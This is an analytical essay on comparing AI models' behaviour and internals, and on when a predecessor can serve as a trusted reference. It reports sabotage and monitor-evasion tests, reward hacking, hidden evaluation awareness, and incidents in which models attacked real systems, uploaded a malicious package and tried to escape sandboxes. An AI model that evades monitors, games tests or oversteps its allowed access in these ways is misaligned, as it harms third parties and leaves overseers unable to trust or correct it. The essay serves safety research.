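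Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to avoid the limits of a fixed list of prompts by using what it calls diffing agents. Each agent is a language model that writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, reads up to five answers from each, and chooses what to send next, for at most ten rounds. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, from different starting prompts.

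Some of the results bear on safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused requests for potentially unsafe content, while 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne.

The team also ran controls. When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference. When one model had a hidden conditional instruction, such as avoiding the letter "e" if the prompt contained quotation marks, the agents often identified the behavior but less often the condition that triggered it. The team then made much subtler changes, such as switching the indentation of Python code from four spaces to two. An agent that could see both models almost always did better than one that could see only the altered model. This is good evidence that comparison helps find changes in a model's behavior.

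The agents also missed Gemma's assumption about women. They reported other differences that seemed true on inspection, including that the altered model no longer mentioned being an AI when users asked for help in dangerous situations. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the altered model, because its training had damaged it in ways more conspicuous than the intended change. That may be fair to the agents, but a commercial update also brings many conspicuous, harmless changes, and a dangerous one could be missed among them just as easily.

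*Hodoscope* (2026) applies the idea to agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions. Its motivating example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which observed that models from OpenAI's o3 onwards found much more sophisticated ways to score well without doing the task. The tool summarises each action, places similar actions near one another on a map, and shows reviewers where one group of models acts differently from another. The reviewers then decide which of the unusual actions are misbehaviour.

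### What internals add

Kempf and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as one built on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods work from the compared models' answers. The sparse autoencoder method feeds those answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts which of Llama's features are active more often on one model's answers. The result therefore does not show that looking inside the compared models is unnecessary.

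Internal evidence matters most when the outputs are the same. One reader of Nanda's post pointed out that if a safe model and a very dangerous one give the same test results, those results cannot distinguish them. Kempf and colleagues think that someone with access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have found the assumption about women. Another reader argued that developers train a model's public answers to look friendly far more thoroughly than anyone trains its internals, so the internals should be less misleading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. At present people can discover them only by trial, but looking inside the model might let developers block them systematically.

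These reasons suggest that internals could show more than outputs, but they do not give a detection rate. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls methods that use internals more promising than watching outputs, but says the benefits depend on whether detection holds up under adversarial pressure. Evidence from internals may also be less persuasive than evidence from behaviour. In reply to Nanda, a researcher who works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control doubted that anyone could convince others of deception without catching the model in the act. Managers may therefore need a behavioural test before they act on an alarm from internals.

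Nanda proposes using internals as one layer among several. A method that is no more accurate than the others still helps, he argues, if it has some signal and makes different errors. Suppose the invented developer adds a behavioural comparison that also catches 60% of flawed models and raises an alarm about 30% of sound ones. If the two methods err independently, clean results from both lower the chance of a flaw to 1.7%, compared with 2.9% for one alone. But 51% of sound models would then set off at least one alarm, up from 30%, and somebody would have to investigate each of them. If the two methods miss the same models and raise the same false alarms, the second adds nothing.

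To find out whether the errors are independent, researchers would have to run both kinds of method on the same planted flaws. Simply adding more behavioural comparisons may not be enough, since fixed prompts and inventive agents both missed Gemma's assumption. An internal comparison is a better candidate for a separate layer because it can detect a change that has not affected the answers. But if it used the same 1,000 prompts, few of which touch on the user's sex, it might well miss the assumption too.

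## The case against inheriting trust from a predecessor

Even a comparison method that never missed a change would show only that the new model is about as safe as the old one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an old coding assistant has a serious hidden flaw, and the new one keeps whatever flaws the old one had. If a perfect comparison finds nothing new, the chance that the new assistant has a serious hidden flaw is still 5%. Lowering that estimate requires examining one of the models by itself.

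### Whether the old model deserved its trust

Developers will use current AIs as references for the next ones, but Redwood Research titled its 2026 critique *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Anthropic says in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected customers, that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions occasionally hid what they were doing. Anthropic calls this undesirable but doesn't think it significantly raises the risk of serious harm, partly because it doesn't believe the model has dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. Redwood's title suggests a harsher judgement, and a comparison with the next model could not show which judgement is right.

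A predecessor's good record also depends on the tools its examiners had. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic writes that its methods had improved since it assessed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and now revealed problems that it could not have detected before. In one test, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability research, and the model running the test returned invented results reporting that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The early version ignored them and told the user that the field was making progress. A feature that researchers had labelled as holding back one's true thoughts was active inside the early version.

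Anthropic attributes the omission to training that taught the model to ignore suspicious text from its tools, and does not consider it a major safety risk. But if Sonnet 4.5 had the same habit, its assessment might have missed it.

Developers also use older models to test new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conducted about 1,800 investigations of Opus 4.5 and scored the results, so any blind spot in Sonnet 4.5 could have affected its assessment of the newer model. Anthropic partly guarded against this with a smaller set of 362 investigations, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 was a second investigator and models from three companies scored the results.

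Claude Opus 4 is probably the best-examined reference model in this family. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and an internal team and METR reviewed it. Both reviewers accepted the estimated level of risk, though Anthropic acknowledges that they doubted some of the arguments and evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the report also applied its conclusion to future models within a stated scope.

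Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4.5 fell within that scope. It said that most of the old argument still applied and that it strongly believed it could make at least as good a case for the new model, but it had done only a preliminary audit. Any doubts the reviewers had about the parts that still applied would also apply to Opus 4.5.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that a misaligned model could pass all of Anthropic's evaluations with a fairly simple strategy, if it settled on one during training without anyone noticing. He still accepts the company's verdict on Mythos Preview. Months of public use are also a reason to trust a predecessor, at least where faults that show up often are concerned.

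### Models that were too weak to do harm

People may have trusted the old model because it could not do much damage. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to complete both an ordinary task and a harmful one without alerting a second model that monitors its actions and reasoning. Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.7% of the time, well above earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was still unlikely to manage serious sabotage without often giving itself away. That reason for trusting it would not apply to a successor with the same inclinations and more skill.

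In another test, the researchers told the model that they would check 10% of its runs and asked it to write "BACKDOOR" in at least one unchecked run but in none of the checked ones. The model has no information about which runs they will check and no way to coordinate between runs, so it has to act rarely and at random. Opus 4.5 could do this only when the total number of runs was trivially small. When Anthropic let it reason privately first, it succeeded 63.3% of the time with 1,000 total runs. That is close to the roughly 70% success rate of the best possible strategy of this kind, which is to act in about one run in 390.

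Anthropic found the weak performance without private reasoning reassuring, and noted that it can currently read the model's reasoning. It warned that the result could become a larger concern if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

The harm a model does depends on how often it attempts something harmful and how often it succeeds. If a successor tries half as often as its predecessor, but each attempt is eight times as likely to succeed, it does four times the harm. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic similarly says that Mythos Preview is by a significant margin the best-aligned model it had released, but probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them.

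Mowshowitz argues more generally in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He considers the absence of a disaster so far only modest evidence to the contrary.

A comparison of the two models' internals would probably show some of the new skill, but managers would take that as a sign that the training had worked. The inclination to misuse the skill would not appear on the list of changes, because the predecessor already had it.

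### Ten small steps

Suppose a coding assistant wrongly deletes files in 1% of its tasks, and each new release has a rate 10% higher than the one before. The next version's rate is 1.1%, a difference that is easy to dismiss as noise. After ten releases the rate is about 2.6%, even though each version was almost as safe as its predecessor. Regulators have had the same problem with chains of medical devices, each approved because it was similar to an earlier one.

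The early steps are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 1.1% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need to run about 163,000 tasks on each model. Telling 1% from 2.6% would take about 1,100 tasks on each.

A model's internals can drift in the same way. In the sleeper-agent experiments, Bricken and colleagues flagged features whose cosine similarity to their original direction had fallen below 0.7, a turn of more than about 46 degrees. A feature that turned ten degrees the same way with every release would have a similarity of 0.98 to the previous version each time, so no comparison between neighbouring versions would flag it. After five releases, it would have turned 50 degrees, and its similarity to the original would be 0.64. If each turn were in an unrelated direction, the feature would take more than twenty releases to reach the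 cutoff.

Anthropic raises this problem in the Opus 4.5 card when discussing a test of creative biology by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Opus 4.5 scored 0.524, compared with 0.488 for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The increase was slight, but biologists with PhDs had scored only 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic did not know what score would indicate danger, so it could use the test only to see whether models were getting much better than older ones. It warns that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, so it did not treat the result as strong evidence that the model was below its next danger level.

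The misbehaviour that Anthropic measures has not risen steadily. When the company tested models on malicious requests in its coding product, without extra safeguards, Opus 4.1 refused 48%, Sonnet 4.5 refused 63%, Haiku 4.5 refused 69% and Opus 4.5 refused 78%. Some deterioration is sudden. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and one measure of susceptibility to it that Mowshowitz cites rose from 0.07% for Opus 4.7 to 0.26% for Opus 4.8. He suspects that Anthropic caused this by removing some training on dealing with hostile agents, which had made the earlier model less honest. A comparison with the previous version should catch a jump of that size, but slow drift is more worrying in behaviour that nobody measures.

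An apparent improvement can also mislead. UK AISI found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 17.1% of scenarios when allowed to reason, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. The next model, Opus 4.6, mentioned being tested even less often. But Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says further analysis suggested the model could often recognise a test without saying so.

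### Repairs and what they cost

A developer can guard against drift by comparing each new model with the same old model as well as the latest one. UK AISI did something close to this when it tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for research sabotage alongside Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But those reference models were also recent, so the comparison could not show any earlier drift.

Comparing a new model with different references can give opposite verdicts. Anthropic gives its models programming problems that are impossible to solve honestly and counts how often they cheat instead of giving up.

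| Model | Cheats with no special instruction | Cheats when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |

Opus 4.5 is better than Opus 4.1 in both columns. It is about equal to Sonnet 4.5 in the first column and much worse in the second. A developer that compared it only with Opus 4.1 would report progress and miss that Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than Opus 4.1, followed the instruction more reliably.

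Keeping an old model as the reference means storing it and rerunning it whenever the tests change. Even then, the results may not be comparable. Anthropic changed its methods for suppressing evaluation awareness between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and says that it cannot compare the two sets of results directly. The list of internal differences will also tend to grow as the models diverge, giving reviewers more to read. The old model may also have had the same hidden flaw as the new one, and because it was weaker, its good record is even less informative about a strong successor.

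Fixed limits do not depend on a predecessor. In one Anthropic trial, experts with PhD-level training wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group that had only the internet. The figure was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4 by only 8%, but its score was just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. A limit like this also helps address the objection about weak predecessors, since it applies to what people can do with the new model.

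Such limits are hard to set in advance, and pressure to revise them grows as models approach them. Anthropic wrote that it might revise this one as it learned more. On a test of AI research skills, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out the capability it was worried about, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The company then relied partly on a survey of 18 staff who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

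By the release of Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic had also rewritten one of its limits for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz says that the old wording covered a model that could significantly help attackers, while the new wording covers only one that can substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. He considers this a weakening, and objects that Anthropic calls it a clarification in the system card but a revision in its policy. Even an unchanged limit covers only what the tests measure, so it doesn't protect against a flaw that the old model had and the tests missed.

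The most thorough fix is to assess the new model at regular intervals as if it had no predecessor. For Opus 4, that took six months and information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Such an assessment addresses the objections about drift and weak predecessors, because it examines what the current model can and will do. But it can't rule out that the model knows how to pass, which was Mowshowitz's worry about Mythos Preview.

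Anthropic has committed to writing such reports for all frontier models that clearly exceed Opus 4.5's capabilities. It did not write a new one for Opus 4.8, because Mythos Preview already existed and was more capable. Mowshowitz thinks that was fair, but he dislikes that the company also skipped much of the manual testing for the same reason. He warns that a developer could double count by holding back a strong model as too dangerous and then using its existence to justify releasing a weaker one without extra precautions, though he doesn't think Anthropic did this.

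Mowshowitz reports, though, that a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training was better than Mythos at running an influence campaign. Before skipping a test because a stronger model exists, a developer therefore needs to know that the other model is stronger at the skill being tested.

Opus 4.8 came out only six weeks after Opus 4.7. At that pace, about four new models would appear during one six-month assessment.

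## What makes an earlier checkpoint a trusted reference

Developers release models faster than they can assess each one from scratch, so they will keep relying on trust in earlier models. How much of that trust can carry over to a new model depends on why people trusted the earlier one. Many people may have used the earlier model without a serious incident, or researchers may have audited it in depth. It may have been too weak to do the harm in question, or the developer may have trained it in much the same way as earlier models that turned out well.

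A record of use is evidence about the particular model that people used. Suppose a coding assistant has done a million tasks, it has a fault that shows up once in 10,000 tasks, and users report one case in a hundred. The fault has then occurred about 100 times and led to one report on average, so there is more than a one-in-three chance that the developer has received no reports. The record also covers only the ways people used the assistant. If nobody let it work overnight with an administrator's password, the record contains no evidence about how a successor would behave in that situation.

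An audit also covers only one model, but the developer can rerun its tests on the next one and compare the results. Weakness is the reason for trust least likely to carry over, because developers train successors to be more capable. The developer can reuse the training process, but only the records and audits of earlier models show whether it produces acceptable ones. These reasons also depend on one another, since a clean record is good evidence only if the model was too weak to misbehave unnoticed.

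### The conditions in Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's (2025) pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 combines most of these grounds. Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model sabotaging people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe is very low but not negligible. It based this on the model's limited abilities, the lack of any sign that it had consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and imperfect monitoring and security. Anthropic wanted the analysis to apply to later models too, so it left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use.

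Anthropic listed 13 claims on which the conclusion depends, with an example of what would put each in doubt.

| Claim | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used new model | It puts a newly fine-tuned model into broad use |
| It knows of no further coherent goals that would raise the risk | An updated audit finds something new and concerning |
| The audit can find dangerous goals in models no more capable than Opus 4 | Researchers show that a misaligned model could get past it, or an audited model attempts something egregious |
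| Tests can detect skills, such as deception, that would defeat the audit | A new method cuts the failure rate on any sabotage test to less than half that of Opus 4 |
| The model has no new abilities that undermine the audit | Its reasoning improves on Opus 4 by three months of early-2025 progress, or much more of it happens outside readable text |
| The model does not perform far below expectations | Its skill at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then declines without explanation |
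| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a risky setting |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the work in one area and no expert checks it closely |
| Security makes it hard to plant software backdoors | A model of similar ability plants one |
| Security makes it hard to steal model weights | A model of similar ability copies them out |
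| No major government relies on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports show a government that has Claude using some language model this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Anthropic learns that one does and cannot address it |
| Progress is gradual | A model has five times the reinforcement learning episodes of the last covered model, or an equivalent gain from pretraining |

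Anthropic exempts an update from a new audit if the update uses less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and Anthropic does not expect it to change the model's alignment. The company expects nearly every other new model to need at least a partial audit, because even a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

Several of the claims concern the people and safeguards around the model, so a successor with identical weights could fall outside the report if a government began to rely on it. Anthropic also limits gains in reasoning relative to Opus 4, but growth in training relative to the last covered model. Two releases that each quadrupled the reinforcement learning would each stay under the fivefold limit but together multiply the total by 16. The limit on reasoning guards against this drift because its baseline stays fixed, provided Anthropic can measure reasoning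 well enough.

None of the claims requires comparing the models' internals. Anthropic does mention internals when it considers whether Opus 4 might be deliberately performing badly to hide its abilities. It writes that it would have hoped to rely somewhat more on evidence from the model's internals if it had not already released models with similar designs and training.

Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions. Anthropic ran a lighter audit, which included automated investigations of the model's behaviour and a test of whether it could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. The audit found no major new concerns, and Anthropic expected the model to behave much like Opus 4 because of how it was built. Anthropic redacted some details of how far Opus 4.1 had advanced. METR saw the redacted text, but other outsiders cannot check the claim of gradual progress.

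Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at recognising tests. No claim in the table mentions evaluation awareness, which Anthropic noticed in the two models during the later stages of the external review. Anthropic therefore had to judge that a change it had not listed in advance undermined the audit. It thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover the two models. The conditions were strict enough to exclude two of the three later models, but Anthropic both wrote and applied them.

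Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 3.7, an earlier and weaker model, was also relevant to Opus 4 because it had trained the two in similar ways. Researchers had spent several person-years looking for misaligned goals in Sonnet 3.7 and found no viable attempt at sabotage. Its behaviour had not changed in major ways after release, and problems seen in public use, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, had generally appeared in testing too. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behave well only under test, Sonnet 3.7 should have behaved differently after release. Anthropic took this as weaker evidence about Opus 4.

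### How later reports used experience with prior models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made this argument under the heading "Experience with prior models". It argued that people had used models such as Opus 4.5 widely, sometimes where the stakes were high, and that Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs if any of these models had consistently pursued misaligned goals. Anthropic had seen none, which suggests that its training tends to produce models without such goals. It considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 that a dramatic change was unlikely, and thought it would probably have caught a smaller one.

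Anthropic gives this argument limited weight. Its case that Opus 4.6 lacks dangerous goals rests on three claims. The first is about what to expect before testing, and this argument supports it together with the incentives in training and the difficulty of making a model misaligned on purpose. The other two are that the alignment assessment found no dangerous goals and that the model probably could not hide them. Anthropic says that none of the three is sufficient alone.

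It also warns that experience with prior models is "not a fully general form of argument". The argument requires experience with a similarly trained model that is not dramatically less capable, and an active search that found no significant warning signs. Even then, the argument could fail if somebody has tampered with the new model's training data. It could also fail if a model decides that it cannot risk being caught and does nothing noticeable for many months, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely at current levels of capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from the same month, has a section with the same heading and rates the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible.

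Readers could dispute how similar the training was. Anthropic says that it scaled up reinforcement learning "by a large factor" for Opus 4.6, but that the rate of behaviour related to reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) did not rise significantly. The exception was a moderate increase in overeager behaviour on tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface. Anthropic does not give the factor, so readers cannot tell whether it exceeded the fivefold limit in the pilot report. In any case, Anthropic wrote a new assessment for Opus 4.6 instead of claiming that the old one covered it.

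Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview gives less weight overall to the comparison with Opus 4.6, because the capability gap between the two models is larger than between the company's previous releases. Anthropic still counts the comparison as some evidence that Mythos Preview lacks dangerous goals, for reasons it partly redacted. The company had also tried and failed to produce subtle misalignment in weaker models by making small changes to its training, but it was less sure that this result would apply to Mythos Preview.

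Anthropic also changed how it described the record of earlier models. The description now began by saying that they lacked the skill to hide misaligned goals reliably across heavy use. The argument thus explicitly depends on the models' limited ability to hide such goals, and it becomes less convincing as that ability improves. Anthropic warned that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably pose more risk. Three days later, it clarified that this warning concerned failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk.

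The August 2026 Risk Report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the report's argument from prior models as follows. Anthropic trained its weaker models in similar ways, so they should behave similarly. It would have detected severe misalignment that affected a wide range of their behaviour, and it has not seen any. Such misalignment is therefore unlikely in Mythos 5 and Model 2. The claim that Anthropic would have detected it depends on another claim, that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

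Mowshowitz accepts the first two parts of the argument from prior models but fears that Anthropic relies too heavily on the third. He also doubts that the company would notice misalignment, since it discovered the incidents described below only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Anthropic calculated that the risk was very low but rated it low because of increased uncertainty.

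Model 2 also shows how hard it is to tell whether two models are similarly capable. Mowshowitz estimates that it was only about a month of progress ahead on one general index, but on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in capability. Without a reliable measure of the gap, Anthropic cannot rule out that the prior model is dramatically weaker.

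### What the 2026 incident review revealed

In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models broke into or attacked real systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models were an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All of them ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to released models.

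Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

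The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. During those seven months, the company published at least three risk assessments that relied partly on the absence of warning signs in earlier models. The incident doesn't directly contradict those assessments, which concerned consistent misaligned goals, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. But it weakens the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment, so the failure to notice is less informative about how well Anthropic monitors its own staff's use.

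Anthropic also revised its understanding of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

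The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged 88% of the time, up from about 11%, that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that it was connected to a live public system. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. These faults are in the model, so fixing the test environment would not restore trust in it.

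Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since built two tests inspired by the incidents. One recreates a security exercise with no permitted solution, and the other measures whether a model tries to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment where it is supposed to work.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox |
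|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. It also warns that the tests may not rank the models precisely. But Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it had reported similar levels of misaligned behaviour in the two models. The June comparison missed the difference because no test then combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

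A comparison would have missed other faults because the predecessors shared them. Anthropic scored its models since Claude 4 on how readily they explained away inconvenient evidence or rules, from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 4, which it had examined closely for the pilot report, was in the worst group, along with Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Comparing neighbouring models in this group would have shown little change. Anthropic had not been tracking this habit closely, and it tested for it in simulated scenarios designed to elicit it.

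The same habit can mislead the monitors that help produce a clean record. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Some of the earlier trust in Mythos 5 is still justified. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. The models had not tried to conceal evidence, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. Mythos 5 might therefore still be an acceptable reference for an assistant that answers questions with the usual safeguards, but not for one that does security work unsupervised.

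### Base model, early checkpoint or last release

A pretrained base model cannot have faults that post-training introduced. Comparing the candidate with its own base model should therefore reveal everything that post-training added, if the method is good enough. But a base model has no record as an assistant, so there is little reason to call it trusted. The comparison also picks up all the intended changes, such as learning to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

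The base model may have faults too. Anthropic believes that pretraining is the root cause of its models' tendency to blackmail in staged tests, and that post-training did not suppress it enough. A reviewer who looked only for features that appeared after pretraining would miss a tendency like this. A shared base model is still useful when comparing two releases. In the pilot report, Anthropic suggested that a lighter audit might be enough for a new model fine-tuned from the Opus 4 base with similar methods and scale.

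When the reference is an early post-training checkpoint, fewer changes separate the two models, and the developer can find out when a change arose. The average score for explaining away evidence fell from about 4.4 early in Opus 5's reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it. Mythos 5.1's score began at about 1.9 and ended at 1.6. These comparisons are informative, but the early version of Opus 5 was plainly the worse model. Early checkpoints also have no public record, and the earliest of the four incidents involved one.

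Comparing checkpoints by their behaviour during training can also give false reassurance. Anthropic flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes for mild forms of this reasoning and only 2.0% of its late ones, but the finished model did far worse than the others in the security exercise. Early checkpoints are better suited to detecting unexplained losses of skill, which Anthropic's pilot conditions treat as a reason to investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

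The last released model is the only one of the three likely to have been both widely used and fully audited. It is also usually the closest in capability to the candidate, so it is the natural choice if the purpose is to inherit trust. However, it may already have the fault, which is Redwood's objection to using current AIs as references. A new model also looks safer when it is compared with a bad predecessor. In the security exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, far fewer than the 82% for Mythos 5 but more than the 22% for Opus 4.7.

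A developer can use the last release to support a claim of inherited trust, and the base model and early checkpoints to help explain where a change came from. Calling all three trusted references would blur that distinction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own criteria for a safe reference model.

### When a reference should lose its trusted status

A model can stop being a suitable reference even if its weights have not changed. The clearest reason is that someone discovers a serious incident in its past, such as the four that Anthropic found. A model can also become unsuitable by failing a new test, because its old audit no longer describes it adequately. Researchers may also find a way to draw out skills that earlier tests missed, which is a reason for doubt under the pilot conditions.

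Trust should also lapse when people use the model in riskier ways, when evidence emerges that somebody tampered with its training data, or when the candidate has become much more capable than the reference.

Withdrawing trust from a reference casts doubt on every model approved through comparison with it, directly or indirectly. Suppose the invented developer approved the second version of its coding assistant because it resembled the first, and the third because it resembled the second. If someone then discovers that the first version had been reading customers' passwords, the developer has to reopen both approvals. It needs a record of which approvals relied on which model, and it has to have kept the old versions so that it can test each one directly for the fault, as Anthropic did when it scored its models back to Claude 4 for explaining away evidence.

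The evidence about Anthropic's own models may still change. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will run for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could find problems in models that Anthropic has not yet linked to any incident.

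## How much of the change the comparison methods capture

Even a thoroughly audited reference model is of little use if the comparison misses what training changed. There are too many raw activations for anyone to read, so every method that compares internals first simplifies them, and reviewers never see what the simplification drops. Researchers have studied the errors of one such method, the crosscoder, in some detail. It can miss real changes and present old features as new ones.

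### How a crosscoder compares two models

The researchers choose one layer, usually near the middle of the network, and run both models on the same text. For every token, each model produces a list of activations at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. The crosscoder then processes the two lists together.

1. Two encoders, one for each model, score how strongly the activations match each feature in the dictionary. The crosscoder adds the two scores, plus a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the feature's activity, a single number for both models.
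2. A sparsity rule keeps nearly all activities at zero, so that only a hundred or so features out of tens of thousands describe any one token.
3. Two decoders rebuild the activations. Each feature has one direction for the candidate and another for the reference. The crosscoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activity and adds up the results separately for each model.
4. A joint loss adds the candidate's reconstruction error to the reference's. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders until the total is as small as possible.

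In a crosscoder, each feature has an activity f, which is the same for both models, and directions d_A in the candidate and d_B in the reference. Apart from a constant, the candidate's rebuilt activations are the sum of f × d_A over all the features, and the reference's are the sum of f × d_B. Any difference that the crosscoder captures must therefore appear in the directions.

The usual measure of that difference is the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths (norms) of the two directions:

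||d_A|| / (||d_A|| + ||d_B||)

If a feature's length is 0.9 in the candidate and 0.1 in the reference, its relative norm is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The feature contributes nine times as much to the candidate's activations as to the reference's, and researchers would normally call it exclusive to the candidate. If both lengths are 0.5, the relative norm is 0.5, and they would call the feature shared. A value near 0 means that only the reference has the feature.

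The formula varies between papers. Kassem and colleagues divide by the sum of the lengths, as above, while Minder and colleagues use the longer of the two in a slightly different expression, which gives 0.94 for lengths of 0.9 and 0.1. The choice can decide whether a feature reaches the reviewer. A feature with lengths of 1.0 and 0.15 scores 0.87 by the first formula and 0.93 by the second, so with a cut-off of 0.9 only the second would list it as exclusive.

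### Why a real difference can look like no change

A crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, and only a few can be active at once. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, while an exclusive feature improves only one. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. Training will select it over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive feature reduces that model's error more.

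Rare features are at a greater disadvantage. Suppose the coding assistant's new representation of being under test has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an old feature for school examinations. If the crosscoder uses the old feature for both, it fails to explain 36% of the new representation, measured by squared length. If testing comes up in one token out of 10,000, a separate feature for it would lower the average loss by 0.000036 per token. A feature for a common programming idiom, active on one token in 100 and lowering the loss on those tokens by only 0.05 in each model, would lower the average loss by 0.001, about 28 times as much. Training therefore favours the idiom, and the examination feature keeps a relative norm close to 0.5.

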